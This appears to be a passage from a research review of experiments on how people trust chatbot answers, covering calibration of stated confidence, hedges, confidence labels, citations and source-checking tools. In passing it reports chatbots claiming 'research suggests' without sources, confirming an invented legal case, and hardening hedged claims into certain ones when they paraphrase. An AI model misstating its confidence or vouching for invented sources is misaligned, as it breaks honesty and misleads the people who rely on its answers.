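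When Theta was wrong and gave links, participants who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. When it was wrong and gave no links, participants answered correctly 19.5% of the time. If everyone would otherwise have scored 19.5%, those who opened links account for a little over half of the improvement. It is unclear why those who didn't open links also did better. People who open links may also be more careful in general.

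The page on Brazil's population gave a figure that settled the question. Opening a source helps less when the source merely lacks the claim, as in most of the flagged student articles, because a reader who doesn't find the claim on one page may assume it is on another.

### Problems that people cannot solve themselves

An explanation could be most persuasive when the reader has no other way to judge the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

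There were five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
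| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column the false trust rate and conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust. Their figures don't fit that conclusion well, because the rate was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which Palod and colleagues attribute to those participants' limited knowledge. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so both that increase and the 7-point improvement with arguments on both sides could easily be due to chance.

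Most explanations did little to help participants who said they could not solve a problem. When these participants saw an argument for the answer, 53.6% of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they saw arguments for and against it, the share was 45.9%.

Participants' feeling that they understood was no better a guide. Those who found the model's full reasoning helpful accepted 86.7% of its answers and judged 55.8% correctly, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Some of the reasoning they found unhelpful may have been visibly confused, which would have been a good reason to reject the answer.

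### How much comes from tone, length and citations

No study varied all three features at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributes to people's trust. Steyvers and colleagues varied tone and length together, and tone seems to have mattered more. They report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if a difference exists than if none does. Each step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure" had a factor above 100 in every group of about 60 participants. The difference between long and short explanations had a factor of only 25, even when they combined all three groups.

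"Tone" here means an explicit statement of certainty. The Steyvers, Kim and Palod teams did not compare fluent prose with clumsy prose, or an authoritative style with a plain one, so Shao's suggestion that fluency itself makes hallucinations persuasive is still largely untested.

The effect of length is also hard to separate from that of content, because a longer explanation usually gives more reasons. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by about 5 points without links and 9 with them. Some of that increase may come from the amount of text and some from the arguments. Testing short explanations padded with sentences that add no reasons would help separate the two.

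Citations that people don't open raise trust slightly, by about 0.4 points out of 10 in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Opening them can reduce people's belief in a wrong answer. A chatbot's links are therefore most useful to the minority who follow them, and may slightly mislead everyone else.

These experiments measured whether participants believed or agreed with an answer, not whether they would publish it. As in the repetition experiments, none of them had to publish anything under their own name. Kim and colleagues also asked participants not to search the web, and Steyvers and colleagues told theirs not to look up the trivia answers. Real contributors can look things up, so these experiments may overstate how many errors contributors would pass on.

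### What users question in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often people question chatbot answers in ordinary use, without an assigned task. They studied conversations, mostly from 2023 to 2025, that users had shared publicly or agreed to release for research. A language model classified each user's reply to the chatbot. Of 368,644 replies to claims that could be checked, 28.7% questioned the answer, by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing it.

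Users were about as likely to ask for support after an answer that expressed strong certainty as after other answers, and slightly more likely to dispute it. This is no evidence that confident wording discourages users from questioning answers. It also doesn't contradict the laboratory results, because the conversations differed in many other ways and a user can doubt an answer without saying so.

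The chatbots often invoked authority without giving a source. Biswas and Lin's software found phrases such as "research suggests" in 31.9% of the answers and web addresses in only 1.3%. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the phrases were false matches, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The saved records may also lack some links that users saw on screen, but many users probably had no link to open.

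Heavy questioning was more common in conversations that began with a request for technical help than in those that began with a writing task. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, Biswas and Lin identified the 10% with the most questioning, where users questioned at least 70% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of the technical conversations but only 5.2% of the writing ones. One likely reason is that faulty code often fails when run, while an invented citation causes no immediate trouble.

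The 28.7% does not measure how often people verify answers. It includes users who only asked the chatbot whether it was sure, as Steven Schwartz did when ChatGPT answered that "Varghese" was a real case. It leaves out anyone who opened a link or searched elsewhere without mentioning it in the chat. The study also had to exclude answers that received no reply, so it misses cases where someone copies a chatbot's last paragraph into an article and closes the window.

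## Experiments on telling users how sure the model is

A chatbot that stated its confidence in each claim could help users decide what to check. This would reduce the errors they pass on only if the stated confidence tracks the model's accuracy and users act on it. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions in separate studies.

### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer six sets of questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. On average, the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, and 79% were.

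The models were most overconfident on hard questions. In one set, they guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. They also estimated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models put the chance at 34.2% when it was 9.6%. For the 20-year range they were underconfident, putting it at 80.5% when it was 92.0%. People show the same pattern. If it also holds when models answer factual questions, they will overstate their confidence most on obscure details, where they are most often wrong.

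A newer model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to detect AI-generated portraits, its average confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked the same model 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. It was at least 90% sure of all 123 answers and 98.5% sure on average, but only 82.9% were right. The grading software marked some right answers wrong because of their format, so the true gap may be smaller.

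The gap was far larger in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of success. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. This selection favours conjectures whose difficulty the model underestimated, which probably widened the gap.

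Some current models do much better. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* tested how well models could guess who wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5's average confidence was 14.9%, and 16.9% of its guesses were right. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 76.2% of the time. The other figures imply that it was right only about 4% of the time when it stated less, so its confidence was a useful guide to which guesses to believe. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's average confidence was 43%, but only 5% of its guesses were right.

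ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

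Training has probably improved calibration, though unevenly. On the life-expectancy questions, the correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.48 for the others. In the portrait test, most of the June 2026 models were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading July models were close to calibrated. These tests compared whole models, so they can't show which part of the training helped. Michael and colleagues note that training on people's preferences might even make models more overconfident.

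Models seem to contain better information about their accuracy than their answers convey. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied, but their stated confidence barely followed it. Adjusting the models' internal activity to align stated confidence with this signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

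### What a well-calibrated model leaves to check

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 claims with 95% confidence and 200 with 60% confidence. Then 50 of the 95% claims and 80 of the 60% claims are false. A contributor who checks only the 60% claims will find 80 errors, or one for every 2.5 checks. Finding the other 50 would take 1,000 checks, or 20 for each error. If the contributor puts 20 of the 95% claims into an article unchecked, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

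A calibrated model may not even separate its more doubtful answers from the rest. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can have no calibration error if it states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A model that is right 79% of the time and always states 79% confidence doesn't help its user choose which answers to check.

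Stated confidence in a claim also says little about its citation, since a true claim can still fail verification.

### An early experiment on hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether people act on an AI's stated doubt, and later experiments have borrowed much of its design. In September 2023, 404 American crowd workers each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. Three groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong.

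One of the three groups saw no hedges (wording that signals doubt). Half of the answers shown to the other two groups began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Said they had searched the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
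| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the search engine's answers by about 6 points and raised accuracy by about 9. The effects of impersonal hedges were about half as large and could be due to chance. The group without AI never saw the search engine's answers but matched them 58.4% of the time by coincidence, and it had the highest accuracy.

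The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge contained no information about whether an answer was right. An exploratory analysis compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

| Type of hedge | Accepted right answers: unhedged | Accepted right answers: hedged | Accepted wrong answers: unhedged | Accepted wrong answers: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
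| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

A hedge on a particular answer seems to have made people more doubtful of it without making them better at judging it. In the first-person group, participants accepted 11.8 right answers for each one they rejected when the answers were unhedged and 8.3 when they were hedged, a fall of 30%. For wrong answers, these odds fell from 1.29 to 0.92, or 29%. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by more percentage points, but the odds are a fairer comparison because nearly everyone accepted the right answers to begin with.

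The first-person group still did better overall than the group that saw no hedges, partly because it judged unhedged answers better. It accepted 56.4% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67.0% in the other group, and slightly more of the right ones. Perhaps seeing a few hedges made people more careful throughout the session. With only about 100 people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

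Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), another early experiment, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Each percentage probably comes from only about 25 responses, since all are multiples of four. Even so, developers can't assume that readers will treat "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" as the same.

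### Marking uncertain words and reasoning steps

A chatbot's answer usually contains several claims, and the model's confidence may vary between them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty help. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree, eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or use a search panel beside it.

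One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. The fourth saw the answer with its words shaded red according to how improbable each was when the model wrote it.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
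|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading uncertain words raised agreement with the AI by about 6 points, whether the AI was right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people, and readers may well assume that unshaded words are reliable. But a word's probability partly reflects the choice of phrasing. A model can split its probability between "about" and "roughly" and then assign a high probability to a false number.

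The diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. With it, participants clicked a link for 31.8% of answers, down from 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7%, down from 34.2%. Their searches were better targeted, covering 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of right ones, but their final answers were no more accurate.

No display clearly improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately used the model's own uncertainty estimates without correcting their overall calibration, so better estimates might have helped. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. A diagram that people can explore may hold their attention better than shaded words, whatever the percentages are.

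### Confidence labels and sources

The largest experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), involved 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Most of the researchers worked at Meta at the time. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, either correctly or incorrectly. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The incorrect drug answer recommended a starting dose five times too high.

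Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or those icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. One version put the confidence label in a more prominent speech bubble. The researchers varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so stated confidence and actual correctness had similarly small effects on the ratings. The effect of stated confidence did not clearly depend on whether the answer was right. Even low-confidence answers averaged well above the midpoint of 3.

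Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again, and the small differences in trust between the types of indicator disappeared. This is unsurprising, since someone who knows whether the answer is right no longer needs a label. A more serious limitation is that participants only rated a screenshot. They could not open a source, and they did not have to decide whether to use the answer.

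### Whether stated doubt helps people tell right from wrong

In these three experiments, stated uncertainty mostly moved people's acceptance of right and wrong answers in the same direction. It did not make people doubt everything, and shading uncertain words even made them more accepting. But two experiments assigned confidence at random and the third used estimates of doubtful quality, so none tested a signal that reliably identified errors.

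The figures for hedges give a rough idea of how good the signal would have to be. A first-person hedge cost 3.0 points of accuracy when the AI's answer was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. If a share w of the hedged answers is wrong, the average gain is

8.4 × w − 3.0 × (1 − w),

which is above zero only when w is greater than about 26%. For impersonal hedges the threshold is about 43%. A model that put a first-person hedge on claims it was 95% sure of, and was well calibrated, would lower its users' accuracy by about 2.4 points. It should keep its hedges for answers that are quite likely to be wrong, which requires the first condition, that its confidence tracks its accuracy.

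People can benefit from a signal that meets this condition. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), participants used an AI search tool to choose between products. On a task where the tool tended to err, 26% chose correctly without highlighting, 53% when the tool highlighted low-confidence information, and 58% when it also highlighted high-confidence information. Accuracy on two easier tasks was high with or without highlighting. This is an early result from a single hard task, but it is consistent with the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, in which wording matched to the model's confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

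A more direct test would give everyone the same answers from a well-calibrated model. Half of the participants would see its real confidence in each answer, and the other half would see the same figures shuffled among the answers. If the first group did no better than the second, people would not be using the confidence figures.

### When a confidence score replaces checking

Expressing doubt about an answer can prompt people to check it. In the 2024 experiment, participants in the group shown first-person hedges said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of the answers with a hedge and 23.0% of those without one. Several participants who saw impersonal or first-person hedges wrote that the AI's uncertainty had made them open a link or run a search.

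Telling users that the model is highly confident can also make them less likely to check its answer. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, before their main experiment. One took "very confident" to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and saw no need to check again. Others thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, or the share of the answer that came from the cited source. Some switched between these meanings during the interview. A contributor who believes that the chatbot has already checked a citation has little reason to open the source.

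Users may also treat a detailed display as evidence. The diagram of arguments gave participants something to examine, and one participant explained that the AI had already summarised "all key information". But the model produced all the arguments and their percentages, so if it got a fact wrong and none of its arguments disputed it, participants could not discover the error by studying the diagram.

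### The costs of hedging

The most direct drawback of hedging is that people reject more right answers. In the 2024 experiment, impersonal hedges reduced acceptance of right answers by nearly 12 points. This may matter less for an encyclopedia than for medical advice, since leaving out a true detail usually does less harm than printing a false one. Hedges also slowed participants down, who spent an average of 2.23 minutes on questions with an impersonal hedge and 1.84 minutes on the others.

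Participants who saw first-person hedges were the least willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges and 3.36 for those who saw impersonal ones. One complained that the AI was too "non-committal" to trust. First-person hedges also did the most to reduce over-reliance, so a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to choose the less effective impersonal hedges or leave hedges out.

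Users lose trust in a chatbot when they find out that it was confidently wrong. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points out of 5 when the answer was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41). But the researchers told every participant whether the answer was right. Someone who copies an unsupported claim into an article may never find out, and would go on trusting the chatbot that supplied it.

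## Whether a stated doubt survives into the published page

The person talking to a chatbot sees its hedge, but an editor, referee or judge sees only the text that person submits. Suppose a student asks about the invented textile mill and the chatbot replies, "I'm not sure, but by 1887 the mill employed about 140 people." The student could look the figure up, leave it out, or delete "I'm not sure, but" and paste the rest. In the last case, the published sentence looks the same as one the chatbot was sure of.

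Contributors have stylistic reasons to delete a hedge. Wikipedia articles have no first-person narrator, and a lawyer can hardly tell a judge that a precedent may exist. A reference list has places for a work's author, title and year, but none for doubt about whether the work exists. Deleting the hedge is right if the contributor has confirmed the claim. If they can't confirm it, they could pass the doubt on elsewhere, for example in the note that accompanies a Wikipedia edit.

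Some hedges probably survive by accident. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults could edit AI-written paragraphs until the text reflected their political opinions. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were slight. A contributor who edits AI text as little as this may leave the hedge in, which gives reviewers an obvious clue.

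No study seems to have tracked whether hedges in a chatbot's answer survive into an encyclopedia article, a scientific paper or a court filing. The closest evidence is about how models and people retell scientific findings.

### Qualifiers lost when a model rewrites

When a student asks the chatbot to turn its answer into an encyclopedic paragraph, the chatbot may drop the hedge itself. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain.

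The level of certainty changed in 38–64% of the scientific paraphrases, 44–75% of the versions written as news, and 13–38% of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Four of the five made between half and three-quarters of the least certain scientific sentences sound more certain. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase named the disease as the cause.

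Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This could matter to someone who keeps asking a chatbot to polish a draft. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase.

Judgments of certainty are subjective, and the people who checked a sample agreed with one another only weakly. Not every model tends to raise certainty, either. When GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, it lowered their certainty about twice as often as it raised it. When models were told to preserve certainty, they raised and lowered it about equally often, but they still changed it in about 40% of the rewrites.

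A model can also keep the hedge but drop a different qualifier. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A conclusion counted as broad if it applied to a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the models were asked only to summarise these abstracts, 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for other doctors.

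These broader claims often still contained "may" or "suggests", so a reader looking for hedges would not notice anything missing. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the Claude models' output did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

The two studies differ on remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, while setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero lowered those odds. Belem and colleagues found that a zero temperature changed certainty more often, and that their own instructions helped somewhat. The studies measured different things, so a setting that preserves one kind of qualifier may alter another.

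### Caveats in human retelling

Journalists, too, often drop caveats, and they rarely add their own. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) examined 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories based on them in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. When a press release included a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of the stories had one, compared with 10% when it did not. For health advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%.

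A caveat in a press release usually explains a weakness of the study, which is useful information. "I'm not sure" gives no reason for the doubt, so contributors would probably delete it more often than such a caveat.

Retelling a finding can make it sound more or less certain. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, had people rate 800 findings from papers alongside the versions in news stories or tweets. The retold version was more certain in about 33% of pairs and, by subtraction, less certain in about 27%. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) reports that journalists tend to play down the certainty of findings from a paper's abstract but overstate findings from its limitations section. Very cautious statements have little room to become more cautious,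 which may explain part of this pattern.

It is unclear whether models change the certainty of claims more often than people do. GPT-5.4 mini found a change in only 23.9% of human-written news versions, a far smaller share than in the models' versions. But Wührl and colleagues' human raters found a change in 60% of pairs drawn from the same collection, so the result depends heavily on who judges and how.

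### How many errors would reach the page

A simple formula shows how much a hedge could matter:

errors published = N × e × (1 − c) × (1 − g).

Here N is the number of claims a chatbot supplies, e is the share of them that are false, c is the share of those errors that the contributor stops, and g is the share of the remaining errors that reviewers stop. If 10% of 100 claims are false, the contributor stops 20% of the errors, and reviewers stop 21% of the rest, then the number of published errors is 100 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.79, or about 6.3.

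All these inputs are illustrative. The value of g comes from Zhao and colleagues' estimate of the share of non-existent references that arXiv's moderators stop. Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of citations to real sources that don't contain the claim.

The contributor's share, c, varies widely with the task. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants asked a chatbot to correct a planted fault in 38% of its faulty responses, or 30% when it had first asked them clarifying questions, though the difference could be chance. They said they had noticed the specific fault in 50% and 40% respectively, so they apparently let some faults pass that they had seen. By contrast, *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians presumably know what they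 said or heard, whereas someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar mill has nothing to compare the answer with.

Now suppose the chatbot hedges six of the ten errors and the contributor stops half of those. The contributor still stops 20% of the four unhedged errors, so 3.0 hedged and 3.2 unhedged errors reach the reviewers.

| Assumption | Errors submitted | Errors published | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
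| No hedges | 8.0 | 6.3 | |
| Hedges mark 60% of errors | 6.2 | 4.9 | −22.5% |
| The same, but contributors stop only 10% of unmarked errors | 6.6 | 5.2 | −17.5% |
| Hedges mark 60% of errors and reviewers see them too | 6.2 | 4.0 | −36% |

In the second and third rows, reviewers stop 21% of both marked and unmarked errors, because the hedges are gone before review. The last row shows what would happen if contributors passed the hedges on and reviewers, like contributors, stopped half of the marked errors. Under those assumptions, losing the hedges at submission would add about 0.9 published errors per 100 claims.

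The formula leaves out the true claims that people drop because the chatbot hedged them. If the chatbot also hedged nine of the 90 true claims and the contributor dropped half of those nine, the article would lose 4.5 true statements, while the contributor would stop only 1.8 more errors than without hedges.

### More trust in claims without a warning

The third row of the table takes into account the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make people more likely to believe the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false news headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. Participants who saw no warnings gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among those who saw some warnings, the average was 0.187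 for false headlines with a warning and 0.229 for false headlines without one.

This effect on belief was tiny, but a second experiment with 1,568 people found a larger effect on willingness to share. Without warnings, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines had a "FALSE" stamp, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the others. The average across all the false headlines was then about 21%, so the warnings did more good than harm.

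Trusting unmarked claims more can be reasonable. In the example with nine hedged true claims, the chatbot marks 15 claims and leaves 85 unmarked, of which four are false. The error rate among unmarked claims is under 5%, compared with 10% overall. But a contributor who relaxes too much may miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

If contributors stop half of the errors marked by hedges but only 10% of the unmarked ones, hedges reduce the number of published errors only when they mark more than a quarter of all errors. If they marked 20%, about 6.5 errors would be published, slightly more than without hedges.

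The errors that a marking method misses may also be the most convincing. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that users may assume someone has checked the rest. Some methods estimate uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. They assign the lowest uncertainty to a false claim when the model repeats it every time.

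It is unclear whether the implied truth effect occurs with chatbots. In their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, but chatbot users have no such assurance that anyone checked an unhedged claim. In the 2024 experiment with medical questions, first-person hedges on some answers may have made people more careful with the rest. If contributors reacted that way and stopped 30% of unmarked errors, published errors would fall by 27.5%.

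Adding "TRUE" stamps to verified headlines removed the implied truth effect, because participants could then see which headlines nobody had checked. A chatbot could honestly stamp a claim "TRUE" only if it had been checked against evidence.

### Checking each claim against its source

A model's confidence that a claim is true is weak evidence that its citation supports the claim. The model could rightly be 99% sure that Paris is the capital of France and cite a book that never mentions the city. So even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated, a contributor could not use it to tell which citations would fail verification.

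A model could attach a confidence level to the claim that pages 88–90 mention the mill's workers, but without the text of those pages, that level would be a guess. Software that has the text can check the claim against it. The reference checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested only compare a reference's details with databases, so they pass a real but irrelevant book.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a checker for AI summaries of medical documents. GPT-5 mini reads the source and rates each summary sentence five times on whether the source supports it. The software flags a sentence if its average rating is at or below a threshold. The researchers set that threshold using examples with known errors, aiming for at most 15% of documents to contain an unsupported sentence that isn't flagged.

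On 46 documents that clinicians had annotated, the checker flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences. In a larger test on summaries of biomedical articles, it flagged 7.7% of all sentences and caught 86% of those that a stronger model had labeled unsupported. Only 4.4% of the sentences were unsupported, so about half of the flags were correct, which makes it manageable for a person to check them.

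If a checker flagged 88% of the ten errors in the earlier example, and contributors stopped half of the flagged errors and 20% of the others, about 5.4 errors would be published, a third fewer than without any warning. Encyclopedia articles would be harder to check, however, because they may cite printed books or paywalled pages. A checker would also approve a false claim copied accurately from an unreliable website.

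The main advantage of checking a sentence against its source, rather than relying on a hedge, is that a reviewer can repeat the check. Once a student deletes the AI's "I'm not sure", readers can't recover it, but anyone with the source can still check the published sentence against it years later. Wiki Education is looking for an automated way to do this across Wikipedia.

### Errors in finished text

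A limited search found no trial that showed contributors a model's uncertainty and then counted the errors they submitted to, or published in, a reference work. The closest was *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts from English into Italian or Dutch. Six saw no highlights. The others saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, on a separate error detector, or on passages that other translators had changed.

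The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the model's text, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them than translators without. The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13, but the model may have assigned these errors a lower probability than it would assign its own mistakes, because it had not generated them.

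Most translators did not think the highlights helped them find errors. Some called them distracting, and some said the highlights missed so many problems that they ignored them and checked every sentence themselves. That is the opposite of the implied truth effect, though professionals with the original text beside them may be unusually willing to check. The experiment also ended with the translators' corrected text, so it measured only the errors that contributors stop, not those that reviewers would.

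A trial for reference works could randomly assign students a chatbot that states its confidence, one that checks each claim against its source, or an ordinary one. The students would write short articles, which experienced editors would review as usual. Researchers would compare every claim with its source at submission and again after review, and count the true claims that students had left out. They would also use saved chats to count the hedges that students had deleted without checking the claim.
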